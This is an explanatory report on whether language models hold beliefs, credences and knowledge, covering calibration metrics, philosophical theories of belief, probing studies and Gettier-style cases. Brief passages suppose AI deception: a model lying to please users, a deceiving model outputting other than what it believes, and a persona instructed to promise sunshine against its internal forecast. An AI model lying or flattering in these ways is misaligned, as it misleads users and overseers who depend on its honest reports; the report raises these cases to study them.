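# Beliefs, calibration and knowledge in AI models, judged from inside and from outside

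## What is attributed to a model, and the two standpoints it is judged from

People who build, test and use artificial intelligence often say that a model believes a claim, knows a fact, or is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call such statements commonplace in research that evaluates these systems, and argue that researchers mostly mean them literally, although the theory behind them is unclear. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, likewise see significant uncertainty about whether ideas like belief usefully describe what the models do.

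The statements still have consequences. A user who is told there is a 70% chance of rain may carry an umbrella, and a developer who wants an honest model needs some way to compare what it outputs with what it believes. Broadly, an evaluator, meaning whoever attributes the belief, can either examine the numbers inside the model or compare its outputs with the facts.

### What a language model computes

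A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

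The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable constants, most of them called weights. Training sets their values. The network predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and an algorithm compares its probabilities with the actual token and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion of these constants, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually then train a model on instructions with good responses, on people's preferences between responses, and on problems whose solutions a program can check.

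When someone uses the model, its weights stay fixed and it runs a new calculation for each input. The network turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates them using the surrounding text. These intermediate vectors are called activations. A final step converts the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

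A model uses the same weights in every conversation, but its activations depend on the input. Suppose one user asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, and another asks the same thing after pasting in a pressure chart. The activations will differ, and the probabilities may too. A figure such as 70% therefore belongs to an instance, meaning the model together with the text it has been given. Nothing in the calculation is labelled a "belief", so somebody has to attribute one.

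### Belief, credence and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025) defines it in almost the same words. The object of a belief is a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People believe that they have heads without reflecting on it, so a model's current output need not mention everything it believes, if it believes anything. Philosophers disagree over whether a belief is a representation stored in the believer or a pattern in what the believer does and would do, and the answer affects what a model would need in order to have beliefs.

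A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, illustrates the need for credences with a physicist who believes both that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her brakes will work. She stakes her life on the brakes every day but would not stake it on fusion, and saying that she "believes" both leaves out this difference. Credences are usually interpreted through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. A person with a high credence in a claim does not always believe it. Many people find it natural to say that the holder of one lottery ticket does not believe it will lose, despite a credence of 0.9999 that it will.

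Titelbaum adds that the number in a credence describes the attitude and is not part of the proposition, so a 70% credence in rain is different from a belief that the chance of rain is 70%. This distinction is important for language models because a model with a weather bulletin in its input can output "70%" simply by repeating the bulletin. Titelbaum also answers the objection that people have no numbers in their heads by pointing out that molecules carry no numbers either, yet temperature describes a gas well. Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they contain many numbers, several of them probabilities, and it is tempting to call one of them the credence.

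Knowledge requires more than belief. The traditional analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) presents it, requires that the proposition is true, that the person believes it, and that the belief has adequate support. Most philosophers accept that each condition is necessary but deny that the three together are sufficient. The support condition rules out lucky guesses, such as when someone is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails and it does. The truth condition makes knowledge depend on facts outside the knower, and a proposition can be true without anyone knowing it, as when a coin lands heads and nobody checks. If a model is certain that it will rain and the day stays dry, the model did not know that it would rain, whatever its activations were.

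Some philosophers also allow a lightweight sense of "knows" that requires only true belief, as when a teacher counts how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. Experiments on models tend to use a sense close to this or even weaker. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge without requiring justification. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible incorrect one and counts the share of pairs in which a score computed from the model ranks the correct answer higher. If there are one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the score ranks the correct answer above three of the four, the model's knowledge for that question is 0.75.

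### Calibration and how to measure it

A model's forecasts are calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, its 70% forecasts of rain are calibrated if it rains on seven of every ten days that get that forecast. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome cannot show it. It also differs from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, only that model's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

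In a twenty-day example, a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain on ten days and a 20% chance on the other ten. It rains on six of the 70% days and three of the 20% days. The table compares these forecasts with two alternatives for the same days.

| Forecasts for the same twenty days | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% on the first ten, 20% on the others | 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.65 |
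| 45% every day | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the first ten, 80% on the others | 0.40 | 0.395 | 0.65 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups of similar confidence, measures the gap between average forecast and actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the first row, it rained on 60% of the days with a 70% forecast and 30% of the days with a 20% forecast, so both gaps are 10 percentage points and the ECE is 0.10. Lower is better, but the result depends on the grouping. If all twenty days in the first row form one group, the average forecast and the actual frequency are both 45%, so the ECE is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

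The Brier score is computed without grouping forecasts. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one. The score is lowest on average only when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so the trick in the table's second row does not work on it. Forecasting the overall frequency every day gives a perfect ECE without distinguishing wet days from dry ones, but the resulting Brier score is slightly worse than the first row's.

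AUROC measures that missing ability to tell cases apart. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn positive case, here a wet day, got a higher forecast than a randomly drawn negative case, here a dry day. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so the very overconfident third row scores the same as the first. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, reports AUROC alongside the other two measures because an estimator can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures.

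Developers seldom publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had some. Even an excellent result would not establish that a model has credences. Keeling and Street repeat other researchers' warning that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

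### A credence about the world, or about the model's own answer

The word "confidence" is used for two different probabilities. One is a credence about the world, such as the probability that it will rain tomorrow. The other, which many experiments record, is the probability that the model's own answer is correct. Sarfati and colleagues, for instance, define a prediction as an answer, a confidence, and an outcome, which is whether the answer is right or wrong.

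On a yes-or-no question, confidence in an answer converts easily into a credence, so 80% confidence in "no rain" amounts to a credence of 20% in rain. But the conversion can change a result. If we convert the forecasts in the first row of the table into answers, the model says "rain" at 70% on ten days and "no rain" at 80% on the rest. The ECE and the Brier score stay the same, but AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.55, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones moderately well while the confidences barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers can't tell what an AUROC measures unless they know whether it was computed from forecasts or from confidences in answers.

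The gap is wider for open questions. If a model answers that five millimetres of rain will fall and gives this 40%, nobody can tell how it would spread the other 60% over the remaining amounts. *CALIBER* also points out that the information a stated confidence can reflect depends on where it appears in the text. A figure given before any reasoning or answer can only concern the model's chance of getting the question right, while one given at the end can concern a particular answer and the reasoning behind it.

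### What shows the model's state, and whose information sets the standard

Suppose that on Monday evening a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday. On Tuesday night, an evaluator who knows it rained looks at the forecast. "Inside" and "outside" can refer to two separate disputes here.

One question is what evidence shows that the model's credence was 70%. The evaluator might point to outputs, such as the model writing "70%", putting a probability of 0.7 on the token "yes", or answering "rain" in 70 of 100 runs. These figures can differ. The evaluator might instead point to the activations from which the model computed its output.

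The other dispute is about how to judge the credence, once it is agreed to have been 70%. Given what the evaluator knows on Tuesday night, the right figure is 100%, so the model was 30 points too low. But 70% may have been exactly right given the text in the model's input on Monday. Judgments of calibration also depend on whose information is used.

We use "inside" and "outside" to describe evidence, and we name the standard after whoever holds the information. Inside evidence is the model's activations and weights. Outside evidence is everything else the evaluator can observe or already knows, including the model's past record and the true answers.

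Output probabilities are a debatable case, because the network computes them just as it computes its activations. Gekhman and colleagues class them as external because they are observable, and this report does the same. Written reasoning is also outside evidence, and it doesn't always show what influenced the model. Sarfati and colleagues found that removing an influential article from the input often changed a forecast but left the reasoning as it was. A model's statements about itself are outside evidence too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a stated confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. Many developers keep their weights private and offer the model only through a website or a programming interface, so most outsiders have only outside evidence.

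Either kind of evidence can be used with either standard. Gekhman and colleagues read activations but grade the reading against correct answers they supply, so their evidence comes from inside the model and their standard is the evaluator's. Smolin and Wilder do nearly the reverse. They infer a single number from a model's outputs and ask whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. In the rain case, that would mean checking whether a model with an inferred 70% probability of rain also advises moving the picnic indoors. The result would not depend on whether it actually rained.

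An estimate can be accurate without being the model's own credence. Suppose researchers have trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates some property from activations, and for Monday's forecast it gives rain 90% where the model wrote 70%. It rained, so the probe was the better forecaster on this occasion, with a squared error of 0.01 against 0.09. But 90% may not have been the model's credence, because the researchers trained the probe on records of actual rain, and it may combine information in the activations that has no influence on anything the model goes on to output.

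## Philosophical accounts of belief and what they require of a model

Whether the probe's 90% or the written 70% was the model's credence depends partly on what a belief is. Philosophers disagree about that, and they developed their main accounts by thinking about people, whose brains nobody can read number by number.

### Representations, dispositions and interpretations

Representationalists hold that a believer has an internal state that represents the proposition and functions as a belief. If Ana believes that there is beer in the fridge, something in her brain represents this, and it combines with her wish for a beer to cause her to go to the kitchen. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, associate the view with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a more specific version, in which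 beliefs are relations to structured mental representations. On their account, such a relation is a belief because it follows the generalisations that describe how beliefs form, persist and change. Psychologists have to discover those generalisations, so experiments help to settle what belief is. The most direct evidence of a belief would come from inside the believer, and behaviour would count as a symptom.

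Dispositionalists identify the belief with the symptoms. For Schwitzgebel (*Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, 2022), Ana's belief about the beer is just a set of tendencies to behave and respond as people with that belief typically do. She tends to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and would be surprised to find none. His first statement of the view, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), also includes cognitive dispositions, such as a tendency to conclude that there is something to offer guests. All these tendencies hold only if other things are equal, since Ana may be too tired to get up.

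In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists assume too much about how a mind works inside. He questions, for instance, which representations cause an action. When Ana walks to the kitchen, her representations of the fridge, yesterday's shopping and her flatmate's habits may all contribute, and it isn't obvious that one of them is the belief about the beer. To find out what a model believes, a dispositionalist would watch its outputs across many situations and use its activations only to predict further outputs. Tendencies to feel things are harder to assess, because nobody knows whether a model feels anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that Schwitzgebel has proposed a modified notion, "belief*", to avoid questions about consciousness.

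Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and an interpreter can best explain it by attributing them. Goldstein and Levinstein name Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as leading interpretationists, and stress that on this view beliefs and desires are attributed together. For example, leaving an umbrella at home fits a man who expects a dry day and wants to stay dry, but it also fits one who expects a downpour and enjoys getting wet.

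An interpreter therefore needs a rule for choosing between the pairs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two versions of the principle of charity. Davidson thought that an interpreter must begin by assuming that the subject mostly believes truths, at least about obvious things like whether it is raining. David Lewis thought that an interpreter should also ascribe the errors that we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. Davidson's interpreter can rely on their own knowledge of what is true, but Lewis's has to work out what someone who had read only Monday's pressure chart would have concluded.

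Interpretationism can draw on evidence from inside a model as well as from outside. Davidson restricted the interpreter to behaviour, but Lewis, in the passage that Chalmers quotes, asks how to get from all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system to his beliefs, desires and meanings. For a language model, those facts would include the weights and every activation.

### The look-up table and the alien

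In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that challenges the view that behaviour is enough to show intelligence. As Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise it in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the machine holds a database of all possible exchanges, searches it for whatever the user has typed, and prints the matching reply. Block offered it as a counterexample to the Turing test, under which a machine counts as intelligent if its conversation seems intelligent.

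The table gives the same replies as someone who believes that it will rain, but nothing in it represents rain. Its replies to "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Should I take an umbrella?" are separate entries, so an engineer could rewrite one without affecting the other. When Ana changes her mind about the weather, her answers to both questions change because they have a common source.

Defenders of behavioural accounts have several replies. One is that the table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. But Block needed only a conceivable case. Schwitzgebel can say that the table feels no surprise and so lacks part of a believer's profile, though this reply isn't available for belief*, which doesn't require experience. An interpretationist can say that the beliefs of the people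 who filled in the table explain its replies better than any beliefs of its own would. This seems right to many people, but it relies on knowing how the machine works as well as how it behaves.

Block's case is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence. No real system can store a reply to everything, so if a system of limited size answers an enormous range of new questions consistently, something inside it must be generating the answers. Millière and Buckner make a related point about language models, which reproduce some training text word for word but have a limited capacity to memorise and also produce text that was not in their training data.

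Schwitzgebel's *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) presents the opposite case, an alien species whose outward behaviour and inner experiences are virtually identical to ours but whose underlying architecture is very different. Suppose one of these aliens goes to the fridge for a beer and is surprised to find it empty. Most people would say, without scanning her head, that she believed there was beer in it. If a representationalist agrees, whatever a scan would show, then the internal state seems to add nothing to the account. If the representationalist disagrees, they have to say that the alien has never believed anything. Schwitzgebel adds that we presumably want an account of belief because we care about predicting and explaining behaviour and experience, and the alien has both.

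A representationalist can answer that content and causal role are abstract, so very different materials can have them. Anything that behaves as flexibly as the alien very probably has states that represent fridges and beer. Her behaviour is good evidence of those states, but her belief doesn't consist in behaving that way. This answer is harder for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum to give, because they tie belief to particular patterns of acquisition, storage and change that the alien might lack. They defend their view empirically, by surveying psychological phenomena that they argue representations, unlike dispositions, can explain.

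Schwitzgebel says he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers could one day point to the representation that a certain person is at school. People are already trying to find such representations in language models, though the idea sounds far-fetched for human brains.

### What researchers have found inside models, and how models act

Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions on representation from several philosophical theories and check each against experiments. Their main case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The model learned to output mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. So the activations carry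 information about the board, which theories like Dretske's require for representation.

However, a probe might succeed even if the activations contain only the list of moves, because it could have learned the rules during its own training and computed the board from those moves. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations so that a probe would read a square differently, and found that the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Block's table would fail this kind of test, because no single change inside it could adjust all its replies to match a new fact.

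The remaining conditions concern structure, history and reasoning. In one experiment on structure, researchers gave GPT-3 grids of numbers with a few labelled directions. After seeing examples of only north and east, it could label south and west, as if it represented how the directions relate to one another. On history, some philosophers hold that a state represents something only if a process selected it for that job, as evolution selected the toad's fly-detecting cells. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process, because it keeps the weights that reduce error. The evidence on reasoning is more mixed, since later work suggested that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules rather than a single compact procedure. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that these conditions come in degrees, and they conclude that language models have robust internal representations.

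That is not yet enough for belief, because a belief also has to guide action. Goldstein and Levinstein think that acting only through text, as most models do, doesn't rule out belief, since a person could live entirely through text and still have beliefs. They find it easy to use beliefs and desires to describe coding agents, which split a task into steps, write and test programs, and revise the plan when it fails. But a user sets the agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and training seems to produce a mix of tendencies with no clear order among them.

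Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and goals to a model. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal guided by one set of beliefs. Each conversation may involve a separate agent that is stable enough while it lasts. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the different answers, in which case the variation would be a sign of lying. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open, and think representationalists can make progress more easily than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but comparatively limited behavioural evidence.

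### Sceptics, enthusiasts and a middle way

Some people think it is a mistake to look for beliefs or knowledge in a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we track the truth because doing so helped them achieve that. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook might likewise do better by representing some physics. Millière and Buckner call the inference from sequence prediction to a lack of knowledge the "redescription fallacy", and add that developers train models for other things after next-word prediction.

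These replies remove a reason for denying that models have beliefs without giving a reason to attribute beliefs to them. They also don't address Shanahan's other argument, which is based on models' sensitivity to wording and is the one that worries Goldstein and Levinstein.

At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ordinary conversation justifies attributing beliefs to models. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, we constantly say that a model answered a question, and mean it literally, and we are reliable at recognising answers when people give them. Answering is an action that makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions. So whatever justifies us in saying that the model answered also justifies attributing beliefs to it, without first examining its activations.

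A sceptic can accept every step of this argument except the first. If answering requires beliefs and intentions, someone who doubts that a model has them should also doubt that it answers, and say instead that it produces text that would be an answer if a person had written it. Our reliability in judging people doesn't settle whether models answer, because people who produce sentences nearly always have the beliefs that go with them, and it is disputed whether models do.

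Chalmers looks for a way to continue the research without first settling who is right. He focuses on propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or credence, that someone takes towards a proposition. He argues that understanding a system requires knowing which propositions it represents and what attitudes it takes towards them, as well as which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude also matters greatly, because a system might believe that a war has started or have the goal of starting one. He sets researchers the long-term challenge of "thought logging", which means building a system that records an AI's most relevant attitudes as they change over time.

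Chalmers suggests using *generalised* attitudes, which can be attributed to a system without claiming that it has a mind. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Researchers could likewise test claims about what a model represents as true without settling whether it believes it in the full human sense. But the results may matter less. Someone who wants to know whether a model is lying, for instance, needs to know whether its representation works enough like a belief for a contrary statement to count as a lie.

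### Whether a model has credences

Keeling and Street argue that researchers' statements about a model's numerical confidence should be read literally, because the alternative readings fail. When researchers say that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they can't mean a token probability, since the claim is about who directed a film, not which word comes next. They also can't mean just a usefully calibrated number, because researchers who want honest models don't settle for imitated calibration.

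Keeling and Street then ask whether the credences exist. On a behaviourist reading, common in economics, a credence is a number that an observer derives from someone's consistent choices. On a mentalist reading, it is a real state of mind that helps to cause those choices. Keeling and Street adopt the mentalist reading for two reasons. The first is that researchers cite stated confidence and repeated answers as evidence, where a behaviourist would cite patterns of choice. The second is that they expect credences to give insight into how a model works.

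The best argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through an environment described in text and then describe the layout. It may do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, or by exploiting statistical patterns in language. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true, which suggests that the model has some attitude towards the statement. That attitude need not be belief, because the probes would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. And a state that marks statements as true or false need not come in degrees. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

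Finally, they claim that even if the credences exist, the usual methods may not measure them. A single stated confidence could differ from the credence by chance, because the program draws replies at random. Asking a hundred times and counting the answers avoids this, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, T. Before drawing a token, the program in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time at T = 1 will answer "yes" about 84% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 60% of the time at T = 2. Yet changing the temperature presumably doesn't change the model's credence.

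Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full list of tokens at the temperature used in training, normally 1. This removes the distortion that other sampling settings introduce, but it doesn't show that the resulting frequencies match a credence, and Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would guarantee a match.

Reading the output probabilities directly raises a different problem, because they are probabilities of tokens while a credence concerns a proposition, and some rule has to connect the two. Suppose a model, asked whether it will rain in Leeds, gives 50% to "Yes", 13% to other tokens that mean yes, 27% to "No" and its equivalents, 8% to "probably" and 2% to irrelevant tokens. The simplest rule takes the probability of "Yes", 50%. A better rule adds the equivalents and gets 63%, but then the credences in rain and no rain add up to only 90%. Dividing 63% by that total gives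 70%, but leaves out "probably", which is also a good answer to the question. There is no obvious way to combine an 8% chance of writing "probably" with a 50% chance of writing "Yes". Rewording the question may also change all the figures.

These objections are strongest against people who hold the mentalist view but measure from outside, because they need a way to infer an inner state from outputs. Behaviourists don't need to make that inference, but they do need a model's choices to be consistent enough to yield a single number. Experiments must determine whether models choose that consistently.

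### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. The usual ways of measuring a person's credences rely on bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did no long-term planning. The coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe make the point about planning out of date, but the problem with bets remains.

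Herrmann and Levinstein want to find a mechanism by which a model marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses that mark to determine its output. They propose four criteria for such a representation, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the marks are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. A state that tracks what is true in a fantasy novel where penguins fly could be perfectly consistent and still fail this criterion, because it would mark "Penguins can fly" as true. Accuracy is required because beliefs should help explain why models do so well, and true beliefs lead to success.

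*Coherence* means that the marks respect logic and meaning. A state would fail this requirement if it marked both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, or if it rated "the cup is to the right of the dog" differently from "the dog is to the left of the cup". The requirement matters in practice because Levinstein and Herrmann found in earlier work that some well-known probes failed on negated sentences.

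*Uniformity* means that one method of reading truth from a model's activations works across subjects. Suppose that a high value in some part of the activations meant "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about numbers. The model would still track truth in a sense, but a researcher who had learned to read the activations from sentences about cities would misclassify every sentence about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that current models lack uniformity, because the direction that separates true from false seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

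*Use* means that the model relies on the marks in producing its output. A state could be accurate, coherent and uniform without being used. A probe would read it perfectly, but if researchers changed it from "true" to "false", the model would answer as before. The probe's 90% forecast of rain may have come from information that the model doesn't use.

Neither accuracy nor coherence can identify a belief without the other criteria. Testing for accuracy requires sentences whose truth is settled, and these also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A probe that scores well may therefore have found a state that tracks one of those properties instead of truth. Testing for coherence doesn't rule this out, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. Use is harder to test than it looks, because a model trying to deceive would also rely on what it actually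 believes while outputting something quite different.

The criteria depend on the evaluator as well as the model, because testing accuracy requires someone who already knows the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this requirement to Davidson's principle of charity. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. They acknowledge that someone who controlled all of a model's training text could fill it with falsehoods, which the model might then reasonably believe while failing the accuracy test. For models trained on specially prepared data, they allow that reasonableness might be the better criterion.

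Uniformity depends on the evaluator's tools, because a state that looks scattered when read with a simple probe may look uniform with a better one. A strict representationalist should find this odd, since a person's beliefs don't depend on whether anyone can scan their brain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this dependence because they are asking when it is useful to call a state a belief, and a state that nobody can locate or read is of little use.

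### Which entity has the belief

So far "the model" has meant whatever holds the beliefs, but the term could refer to several things. Philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which people have even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. Chalmers places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations. On this division, the belief that Paris is the capital of France might be in the weights, but a belief about tomorrow's rain in Leeds could hardly be, because it depends on the chart that one user pasted in.

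Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that counts against the weights having beliefs, even in the case of Paris. Helton holds that anyone who has a belief ought to change it in response to strong contrary evidence, and that anyone who ought to do something must be able to do it. So anything that cannot change its mind in response to such evidence has no beliefs. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations respond to new evidence in the text. On Helton's premises, an instance could therefore have beliefs although the weights could not.

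Goldstein and Levinstein's reply to the problem of instability also supports treating each instance as a separate believer. They suggest that if someone asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, there may be two agents, the second of which has no interest in poetry. This makes each believer more consistent, but it also means there are a great many believers, most of which last a few minutes. It also limits what an experiment can show, since a belief that researchers measure in one conversation may be absent from the next.

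Beliefs might also be attributed to the persona, the character that a model presents. Suppose a travel company instructs a model to play a tour guide who always promises sunshine. The guide says that tomorrow will be dry, recommends sandals, and maintains the forecast when questioned. An interpreter who saw only the conversation could reasonably say that the guide believes it will be dry. A researcher reading the activations might find a state that represents rain as likely and that shapes other parts of the output, such as a suggestion to visit the covered market. One could then say that the instance believes it will rain while playing a character who believes it will be dry.

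Goldstein and Levinstein treat questions about representation as mainly about the language model, and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot that developers build from it. If that is right, inside and outside evidence can conflict without either being wrong, because the inside evidence may describe the language model's beliefs and the outside evidence the chatbot's.

The believer might also be only part of a system. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) considers an AI agent that examines source code and soundly concludes that it contains a security hole. A reviewer with an excellent record then warns, wrongly in this case, that investigations of this sort are usually defective. The part of the agent that assesses its own work accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something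 while also believing that one's present evidence doesn't justify it.

Agolli argues that a veto, the obvious remedy, can make the agent worse by having it drop every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Agolli gives an invented example of a thousand conclusions that have all received a warning. An internal signal determines whether the agent keeps a conclusion, but the self-assessment cannot consult that signal and relies on a separate check.

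| Internal signal | Separate check | Agent | Self-assessment | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| present | favourable | keeps | approves | 38 | 1 |
| present | unfavourable | keeps | rejects | 57 | 44 |
| absent | favourable | drops | approves | 2 | 19 |
| absent | unfavourable | drops | rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the thousand cases. But a veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and in 57 of those the self-assessment is wrong. If the agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each defective one, the veto lowers its score from 50 to 37. The rejections still help in deciding what to recheck, since 44 of the 101 rejected conclusions are defective, compared with only one of the 39 others the agent keeps.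 Agolli notes that no study has shown that any current system is built this way, although experiments have found that models' activations can contain information about their errors that is missing from their self-reports.

Such an agent may not really hold two conflicting beliefs. If it writes "the function can be exploited" in reply to one prompt and "my analysis does not justify that" in reply to another, it may simply be responding to two prompts. For Agolli, the conclusion counts as a belief only if the agent uses it as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and acts on it. The self-assessment counts as a judgment if it determines how the agent qualifies its report and whether it asks for verification.

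Agolli proposes a test that intervenes both inside and outside the agent. Researchers would first change the internal signal while keeping the warning the same, and check whether the agent's conclusion changes but its self-assessment doesn't. Then they would keep the signal strong, change the reviewer's record, and check whether the self-assessment changes but the conclusion doesn't. If both predictions held, the two states would have separate grounds, and a single attitude expressed inconsistently could no longer explain the conflict.

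Neuropsychologists use the same pattern of results as evidence that two abilities rely on separate mechanisms. The pattern would therefore fit two components with one attitude each about as well as it fits one agent in conflict with itself. Which description is better would depend on whether both states feed into the same reasoning and action, as they do in a person who keeps a belief while worrying about it. Agolli's argument against the veto holds either way, because a designer who lets one process overrule the other needs to know which is more often right when they disagree.

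## Philosophical accounts of knowledge and whether a model can meet them

An AI agent can correctly believe that some code contains a security hole without knowing it, because knowledge also requires adequate support, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued that even a well-supported belief can be true by luck.

### Knowledge and luck

Roderick Chisholm gave a well-known case of this kind. A man looks into a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but a real sheep is grazing out of sight behind a hill. The man's belief is true, and reasonable given what he saw. Most philosophers still deny that he knows this, because the sheep that makes his belief true has nothing to do with why he holds it.

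A language model could be in the same position. A user asks whether it will rain in Leeds on Tuesday and pastes in a pressure chart, not noticing that it is last year's chart saved under this year's date. The model reads the chart correctly and forecasts rain, and it rains. If the model has beliefs at all, its belief that it would rain was well supported but true by luck. If the chart had been the right one and had looked the same, the model's input, activations and output would have been identical, and the model could well have known that it would rain. Only someone who checks where the chart came from can tell the two cases apart.

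Many later philosophers try to exclude luck by asking what would have happened in other circumstances. Robert Nozick, for example, required that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. The man in front of the field fails this test, because he would have taken the dog for a sheep even if the real sheep had wandered off. The model fails it too, because it would have forecast rain from the old chart whatever Tuesday's weather was going to be.

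### Reasons and reliable processes

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that the believer must be able to find the justification by reflecting. Externalists hold that it can depend on facts the believer has no access to. The best-known externalist theory is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, set out in 1979. The simplest version is that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Beliefs that come from good eyesight or memory are therefore justified, unlike those that come from guessing or wishful thinking.

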